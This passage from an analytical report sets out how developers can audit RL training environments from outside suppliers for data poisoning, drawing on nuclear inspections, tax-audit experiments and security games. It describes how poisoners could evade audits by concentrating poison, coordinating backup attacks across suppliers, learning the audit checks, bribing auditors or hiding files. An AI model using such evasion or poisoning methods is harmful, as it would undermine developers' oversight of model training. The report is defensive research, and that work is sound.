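| 1 point for one poisoned delivery, nothing for more | 0.6 | 0.5 |
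| 1 point for two poisoned deliveries, nothing for one | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 1 point for each poisoned delivery | 1.2 | 1.37 |

Independent audits do better against an attack that needs a set amount of poison, but worse when every extra delivery does more damage. In the last row, the poisoner attacks every time, and independent audits miss all four deliveries 32% of the time. The figure of 1.37 also depends on the poisoner keeping the earlier gains after an audit finds poison. If the developer could remove all the earlier poison, the figure would drop to 0.69.

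### Random inspections at the IAEA

The IAEA inspects some nuclear sites at random dates and times, with little notice. In *Random Inspection Planning For Misuse Detection In Safeguards*, Krieger, Bevill and colleagues (2021) describe how the agency can plan these visits to detect undeclared work at declared facilities. For each possible plan, they calculate the chance that a facility gets at least one visit a year and the chance that inspectors detect misuse within T days of its start, where T is the number of days for which the misuse leaves traces. They recommend the plan with the highest detection probability, unless the agency has other requirements, such as a cap on the number of visits or as much unpredictability as possible. They also demonstrate a prototype planning program called TRIPS.

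This method suits environments that run on a supplier's own servers, where poison can come and go. Suppose the auditors test such an environment on random days, 12 times a year on average. If the server gives corrupted scores for one week, they have about a 21% chance of testing it during that week. If the corruption lasts 30 days, the chance is about 63%. (These figures are an illustration, and assume that a test during the corruption always reveals it.)

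A frozen environment keeps its traces, so the deadline for auditing it is the start of training. *Detection probabilities for random inspection in variable flow situations* deals with a similar deadline at plants that make uranium fuel. It calculates detection probabilities for random inspections of incoming and outgoing material, using realistic delivery schedules and the time material stays on site. A developer could record how long environments wait between delivery and training, and make sure even the shortest wait leaves time for an audit.

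### Why a find after training is worth less

Avenhaus and Krieger distinguish two aims for inspections over time. One is to detect a violation as early as possible, and the other is to detect it before a critical time, after which the inspector has lost. The IAEA bases its critical times on how long a state would need to turn material into bomb parts. These times range from seven days for metallic plutonium to a year for low-enriched uranium.

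Training is a critical time of this kind for poison. A developer who finds the poison before training loses little. Afterwards, more training on clean tasks may not remove what the model has learned, as in Boisvert and colleagues' experiments. The developer may then have to go back to a copy of the model saved before the poisoned training and repeat everything done since. If the model has meanwhile written environments for its successor, the developer has to check those too.

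Suppose a poisoner puts one poisoned environment in each of ten deliveries, each does the same damage, and the developer audits 5% of every delivery. If the developer waits for all ten deliveries before training, and one find leads it to the other nine, the audits prevent 40% of the damage on average. If it trains on each delivery as soon as the audits are over, they prevent only 24%, because the model has already learned from some of the poison by the time of a find. (This too is an illustration.)

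The difference disappears if the attack does nothing until all ten environments are in use, since finding poison at the tenth delivery still stops it. But the developer can't count on a threshold that high, and a second supplier would need to add less poison to reach it because some is already in the model. Holding deliveries back for a few weeks is safer where the training schedule allows it.

Finding a poisoned environment late is still useful. The developer learns which supplier to stop using and what behaviour to look for in its models, and may learn this before releasing the model to the public.

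### What to do after a find

Most of these games end when an inspector detects a violation. Avenhaus and Krieger describe a version by Sakaguchi in which the game continues after a detection. Suppose a poisoner can earn 1 point from each of four deliveries and the developer makes one visible audit. The poisoner expects 1.2 points if detection ends the attack and about 2.1 if it doesn't, so in this example ending the attack upon detection cuts the poisoner's expected gain by over 40%.

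The developer should first stop training on anything from that supplier, and then widen the sample. Suppose the supplier has delivered 200 environments, and one of the ten that the developer audited was poisoned. If nine of the other 190 are poisoned too, 60 more audits have a 97% chance of finding at least one of them. This helps distinguish a wider attack from an isolated fault. Finding nothing in the 60 audits doesn't clear the supplier, however, because a poisoner may have concentrated the poison in one or two environments.

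Sampling is a poor way to clear the rest of the collection, because the developer would need to audit 189 of the 190 environments to have a 95% chance of finding all nine. It should therefore audit every environment from that supplier or discard those it can't audit. It should do the same for environments from elsewhere that share an author or code with the poisoned one.

The search should cover batches that the developer accepted earlier, including environments that passed an audit, because the auditors now know what this poison looks like and may recognise something they missed. If the developer has already trained on any of those batches, it should test the resulting models for the behaviour that the poison rewards.

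The developer should avoid telling the supplier how auditors recognised the poison. Suppose auditors use two independent checks, each with a 50% chance of recognising poison, so together they recognise it 75% of the time. With a 5% audit rate, they would have a 32% chance of catching an attack with ten poisoned environments. If the next poisoner learned how to evade one of the checks, that chance would drop to 22%. The developer can hide which environment failed and why by rejecting the whole delivery and asking for records on everything in it.

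This secrecy is hard on an honest supplier, who can't answer an accusation without seeing the evidence. An outside examiner, bound by confidentiality, could review the evidence and hear the supplier's explanation. Other developers may have bought the same environment, so the developer should warn their auditors directly and give them enough detail to find the poison.

The developer should keep a separate reserve for the extra audits. If it takes them from its budget for other suppliers, poison in those suppliers' next deliveries is less likely to be caught. An intelligence service with recruits at two suppliers could plant crude poison at one to draw the auditors away from the other.

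## Testing the plan: planted poison and evidence on how people respond to audits

A developer can calculate a detection probability before auditing anything, but the calculation may rest on wrong assumptions. Auditors may skip environments that won't run, suppliers may find out about the draw, and poison may be harder to recognise than expected. The developer can look for such problems by planting harmless defects and counting how many its auditors find.

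### Asking a red team to beat the sampling rule

A red team attacks a system on its owner's behalf to find weaknesses. In this test, the developer tells the team the sampling rule and anything suppliers could have learned from earlier rounds, but not the result of the random draw. The team then places harmless, marked defects where it expects the audit to miss them. Ideally, the defects arrive in a cooperating supplier's normal delivery, so the test covers everything a real supplier would see.

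In the three-supplier illustration, the exponential rule had a worst-case detection probability of 76%. To check this, the developer can run its drawing program 10,000 times with new seeds and count how often the list includes at least one of the team's environments. This takes very little computing time and measures the rate to within about one percentage point. A result well below 76% means the calculation left out a placement or the program doesn't follow the rule. A result above 76% is less informative, because the team may have chosen poor hiding places.

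Detecting an auditor who replaces a broken environment with a working one takes real rounds, because simulated draws leave out the auditor's behavior. Each real round gives only one yes-or-no result. If auditors catch the team in 15 of 20 rounds, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 53% to 89%. Real rounds are therefore better for finding mistakes in the procedure than for measuring that rate.

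*A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) discusses similar tests for airports. It rates red teams as realistic but expensive and hard to repeat, partly because some guards must know about the test so that nobody gets hurt. A developer can repeat the test more safely, but has to keep the planted defects out of training. Somebody outside the audit team should keep a list of the defects, and the developer should restore clean copies and check their hashes before training starts.

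### Measuring how often auditors recognise poison

Most of the red team's defects never reach an auditor, so they help little in estimating the identification probability q. To measure q, the developer can plant defects after the draw, in the copies that auditors are about to examine. The frozen originals stay unchanged and go to training if they pass.

If auditors find k of m planted defects, the estimate of q is p = k/m. Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval for it:

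[p + z²/(2m) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/m + z²/(4m²))] / (1 + z²/m), with z = 1.96

For 45 finds out of 60, the estimate is 75% and the interval runs from about 63% to 84%. The developer should carry both ends through the detection formula. With 100 audits of 2,000 environments, the approximate results are:

| Poisoned environments (illustration) | q = 63% | q = 75% | q = 84% | Perfect audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
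| 10 | 27% | 32% | 35% | 40% |
| 20 | 47% | 53% | 58% | 64% |
| 50 | 80% | 85% | 88% | 92% |

A cautious developer would plan with the 63% column. Planting four times as many defects would narrow the first row's range only from 27–35% to about 30–34%, so the developer might do better to spend the money on more audits.

The interval accounts for chance but not bias. If one engineer writes all 60 defects, auditors may learn to recognise that engineer's style, and a real poisoner may hide things better than any colleague. Several people should write the defects, and at several doses, because q depends on the dose. But splitting 60 defects among three doses leaves 20 at each, and finding 15 of 20 again gives an interval of 53% to 89%.

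Auditors may also behave differently during a test. If 60 of 100 environments contain a planted defect, they will expect to find one and look harder than usual. It is better to plant a few defects in every round, and to have auditors finish examining an environment even after they find a defect, since it could also contain real poison.

A developer can use the same exercise to measure false accusations by auditing trusted environments that contain honest bugs. Sixty such audits without a false accusation are still consistent with a rate of nearly 5%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 such audits, and below 0.1% about 3,000. A developer is therefore unlikely to know its false accusation rate as precisely as the game with false alarms requires.

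### What taxpayers do when they expect an audit

Planted defects test the auditors, but they can't show whether the threat of an audit would deter a poisoner. The best evidence on deterrence comes from randomised experiments that tax authorities have run on real taxpayers.

In January 1995, Minnesota's revenue department sent letters to 1,724 randomly chosen taxpayers saying it would closely examine the returns they were about to file. *The Minnesota Income Tax Compliance Experiment* (Coleman, 1996) compared them with a control group that received no letter. Among people with incomes up to $100,000, the letter increased state tax payments by an average of $87, or about 6%, with a standard error of $36. The sample included extra people with low incomes or a high risk of evasion. When Coleman weighted it to match the state's population, the increase was $41 and no longer statistically significant,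 although a more precise measure, the balance due at filing, still showed an effect.

The increase was larger among people with more opportunity to cheat. Those with business or farm income who also paid estimated tax paid $186 more, almost 10%. In *Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit*, Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod interpret the overall increase as a sign that some people had been underpaying.

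People with incomes above $100,000 reacted differently. Coleman found no clear change in their average tax, but a test less sensitive to extreme values showed a modest fall. Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod (1998), in *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance*, describe a sharp fall in reported income and suggest it makes sense if an audit is a negotiation. Later researchers noted that the fall was not statistically significant. If the fall was real, some well-advised people may have responded to the threat of an audit by preparing to argue instead of reporting more income.

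*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2010) describes a larger experiment with about 42,800 Danish taxpayers. In the first year, the tax authority audited half of them without warning and none of the others. The next year, it sent letters to some of the employees in both halves, announcing either a certain audit or a 50% chance of one.

Danish taxpayers receive a return that the authority has already filled in. Among employees who got no letter warning of an audit, 13.4% changed the return. A letter raised that share by 1.65 percentage points, almost entirely through changes that increased the tax due. The effect was about twice as large when the audit was described as certain as when its chance was given as 50%. The first-year audits also raised reported income the following year by an average of 2,554 kroner (about $490), equal to 45% of what the audits had uncovered.

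Nearly all of that increase was in self-reported income, which the authority could learn about only from the taxpayer. Employers and banks report most Danish income directly, and the audits found that people had evaded tax on only 0.3% of it, compared with 37% of self-reported income. According to the NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, self-reported income accounted for about 5% of total income but 87% of detected evasion. Kleven and colleagues conclude that tax authorities should put more money into independent reporting than into audits of self-reported income. A developer could do something similar by having someone other than the supplier write correct and incorrect answers for every task, then running them through the scoring code.

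Audits also have to be good enough to deter people. Kasper and Alm's *Audits, Audit Effectiveness, and Post-audit Tax Compliance* reports a laboratory experiment in which effective audits made people more honest afterwards, while ineffective ones made them less honest. A supplier whose poison passes an audit may likewise conclude that the next attempt is safe.

These experiments support the assumption that people respond to the chance of being caught. But they measured averages over large groups, mostly honest people who were afraid of a fine. The 6% increase in tax could have happened even if the most determined cheats carried on as before, and a developer may face one patient, well-funded attacker with a single goal. The letters also threatened at least a 50% chance of an audit, so we can't infer from them how people would react to a 5% chance. The results are a reasonable guide to how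 a supplier's employee who is tempted but fears prison would behave, but a poor guide to how an intelligence service would.

### Inspection games in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments can test the equilibrium calculations more directly, because the researchers set the payoffs. In *Discretionary Sanctions and Rewards in the Repeated Inspection Game*, Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2015) paired an "employer", who chose whether to inspect, with an "employee", who chose whether to work or shirk. An employee earned 20 points by working, 35 by shirking without an inspection, and 15 by shirking with one.

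In equilibrium, employers inspect 75% of the time and employees shirk 75% of the time. In the experiment, employers inspected 70% of the time, close to the prediction, but employees shirked only about 46%. At that inspection rate, shirking earned an average of 21 points, which means many employees passed up a small gain from cheating that a professional poisoner would probably take.

Some employers could also spend points to punish or reward an employee after an inspection. Either option cut shirking to 29%, and rewards that didn't require an inspection cut it to 15%. In a single round, a selfish employer would never spend points on punishments or rewards, so theory predicts that these options have no effect. But the same people played repeatedly, so an employer's behaviour in one round could influence the next. *Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) reports a separate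 experiment in which fines deterred cheating, as theory predicts.

Rewards, such as longer contracts after clean audits, might encourage honest suppliers to work more carefully. A patient poisoner would accept the same rewards and wait to attack, so the developer should never offer fewer audits as a reward.

### Patrols at airports and on trains

Security games have been used in practice for almost two decades, but nobody has measured how many attacks they prevent. Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR in August 2007 to randomise vehicle checkpoints and dog patrols. Taylor and colleagues, who include some of ARMOR's developers, reviewed the evidence for it.

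In calculations with ARMOR's model, three dog teams on its schedule protected the airport better than six on a uniformly random one. This comparison assumes that attackers have the preferences in the model and act on them optimally. In a computer game about pirates and treasure, human players also did worse against ARMOR's schedules than against uniform ones, whether or not they could observe the defender's strategy. The game tested the schedules against people who were trying to beat them, though not against terrorists.

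The airport record is harder to interpret. In January 2009, seven stops at checkpoints uncovered firearms and led to five arrests. Taylor and colleagues call this encouraging, but there was no comparison period, and nobody knows how many weapons got through. A larger budget had also paid for more checkpoints. Police officials credited ARMOR with making the airport safer, but this was their professional opinion, not a measured effect. Taylor and colleagues accept that deterrence is generally impossible to measure directly, because nobody can count the attacks people decided against.

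The clearest field result comes from ticket patrols on Los Angeles trains. In *Security Games in the Field*, Delle Fave, Brown and colleagues (2014) compared two ways of scheduling these patrols over 21 weekdays. Patrols with game-theoretic schedules caught an average of 15.52 fare-dodgers per half hour. Patrols with random schedules, which officers could adjust using their own judgement, caught 9.55, a statistically significant difference. This shows that the game-theoretic schedules sent officers to better places, but not that fewer people dodged fares.

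The same team also ran a counter-terrorism exercise with 80 officers. Observers rated security higher on 11 of 12 questions under the game-theoretic schedules, but these were always tested after the human-made ones, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The U.S. Coast Guard reports that a similar program in Boston removed predictable patterns from its patrols and sent more patrols to important targets. This confirms that the program changed the patrols as intended, but not that it changed any attacker's plans.

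Kim and colleagues cite such deployments as a "proven track record" and credit them with saving the US government over $100 million. The savings figure comes from cost-benefit analyses, and a developer can't use it to estimate how often audits would stop a poisoner. The field evidence supports randomising with unequal probabilities more strongly than it supports any claim about deterrence.

### How people adapt to inspections

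Studies of pollution monitoring show more clearly what people do when they know when they will be checked. Under the US Clean Air Act, some monitors record air quality only every sixth day, on a published schedule. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to show that the air was significantly worse on the other days, mainly because polluters cut back on monitored ones. Oil & Gas Watch's *EPA study* (2026) reports newer findings from a US government inspectorate: when monitors were offline, fine soot was about 4% higher for daily monitors and 9% higher for those that take readings every third day.

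People can also learn from surprise inspections. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) gives a fuller account of the experiment with Chilean fish vendors. During a ban on selling hake, the government randomly varied how often and how predictably inspectors visited markets, and researchers sent undercover shoppers to try to buy it. Visits worked better when they were unpredictable, as expected, but also when they were less frequent. More visits gave vendors more chances to learn what inspectors overlooked, such as fish hidden out of sight.

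This is a reason to hide audits from suppliers, but not necessarily to do fewer of them. A vendor will see an inspector at the stall, but a supplier need not know which frozen environments the auditors have opened. If a supplier does see the audits, the developer should repeat its planted-defect tests periodically, because q may fall as the supplier learns from them.

### Opponents who misjudge the odds

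A poisoner who misjudges the sampling rule can't reduce the chance of being caught below the worst-case detection probability, but may be harder to deter, because deterrence depends on what the poisoner believes. Suppose the true detection probability is 40% and a poisoner would give up if they thought it was above 33%. If they believe it is 20%, they will attack, and will probably succeed.

The Danish results suggest that such beliefs can change, since people reported more income after an audit. A developer could publish how often its auditors catch the red team, without revealing where the team hid its defects. That rate would be more convincing than a calculated probability. But publishing a low rate could encourage attacks, so the developer should decide on a publication policy before it knows the results.

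### Suppliers who work together

Under the exponential rule, two suppliers gain nothing by splitting one attack between them, but they can gain by preparing a backup. Suppose each supplier plants ten poisoned environments, either set is enough for the attack, and the developer audits 5% of all environments with perfect accuracy. If the developer discards only the environments of suppliers caught with poison, the attack fails only if audits catch both suppliers.

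| Attack (illustration) | Auditors find some poison | A complete attack survives |
|---|---|---|
| One supplier, ten poisoned environments | 40% | 60% |
| Two suppliers, ten each | 64% | 84% |

The backup makes both discovery and a successful attack more likely, so an attacker who cares only about success would use it. The developer's best response to any discovery is to search every supplier's environments for poison that rewards the same behaviour, even if the suppliers have no known connection.

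Colluding suppliers can also compare what they know about past audits, or put the same oddity in both collections so that it looks normal. Tests should therefore include a red team that controls two suppliers. *Detection and Deterrence in the Economics of Corruption* (Spengler, 2014) offers some theoretical help by analysing inspection games with two parties who may collude, but the experiments described above mostly tested people acting alone.

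### Auditors who are bribed or deceived

Hiring outside auditors doesn't guarantee independence. In 2016, China's central government took control of air-quality monitoring stations from city governments, some of which had sprayed water near the sensors to lower the readings. It gave the work to six private companies and paid them itself. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that cities then became more likely to buy other services from the company that monitored them. The probability rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%.

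After these contracts, the stations reported less pollution, but satellite measurements didn't change. Fisman and colleagues estimate that, in cities with such contracts, collusion cancelled between 65% and 130% of any improvement from the reform. A developer should therefore ask whether its auditors do other business with the suppliers they examine. Banning such business may reduce the number of firms willing to audit, which Fisman and colleagues suggest may be why the Chinese government didn't ban it.

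The inspected party can also interfere with the evidence. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou tested whether shutdowns of more than 1,300 US pollution monitors coincided with forecasts of bad air. They found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. For training environments, the equivalent warning sign would be files or servers that tend to be unavailable when an auditor asks for them.

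Random assignment limits the damage that one corrupt auditor can do. Suppose ten auditors share the 100 audits equally, honest ones recognise poison 75% of the time, and a poisoner with ten environments has bribed one of them. If the developer assigns audits at random, the detection probability falls only from 32% to 29%. If the bribed auditor always handles that poisoner's company, it falls to zero. (These figures are an illustration.)

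Planted defects can expose an auditor who approves everything from one supplier. An honest auditor who catches 75% of planted defects would miss six out of six only about once in 4,000 times. But an auditor who knows exactly which environments to approve can report every planted defect in the others and look excellent. To catch this auditor, the developer needs a second auditor to repeat a random share of the audits without seeing the first results.

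The second auditor must also be able to notice things the first one misses. If AI agents do the audits, ten copies of the same model may all overlook the same poison, and assigning the work randomly among them then gives no protection. The developer should use different models or human auditors for the repeat audits, and measure how often they miss the same planted defects.
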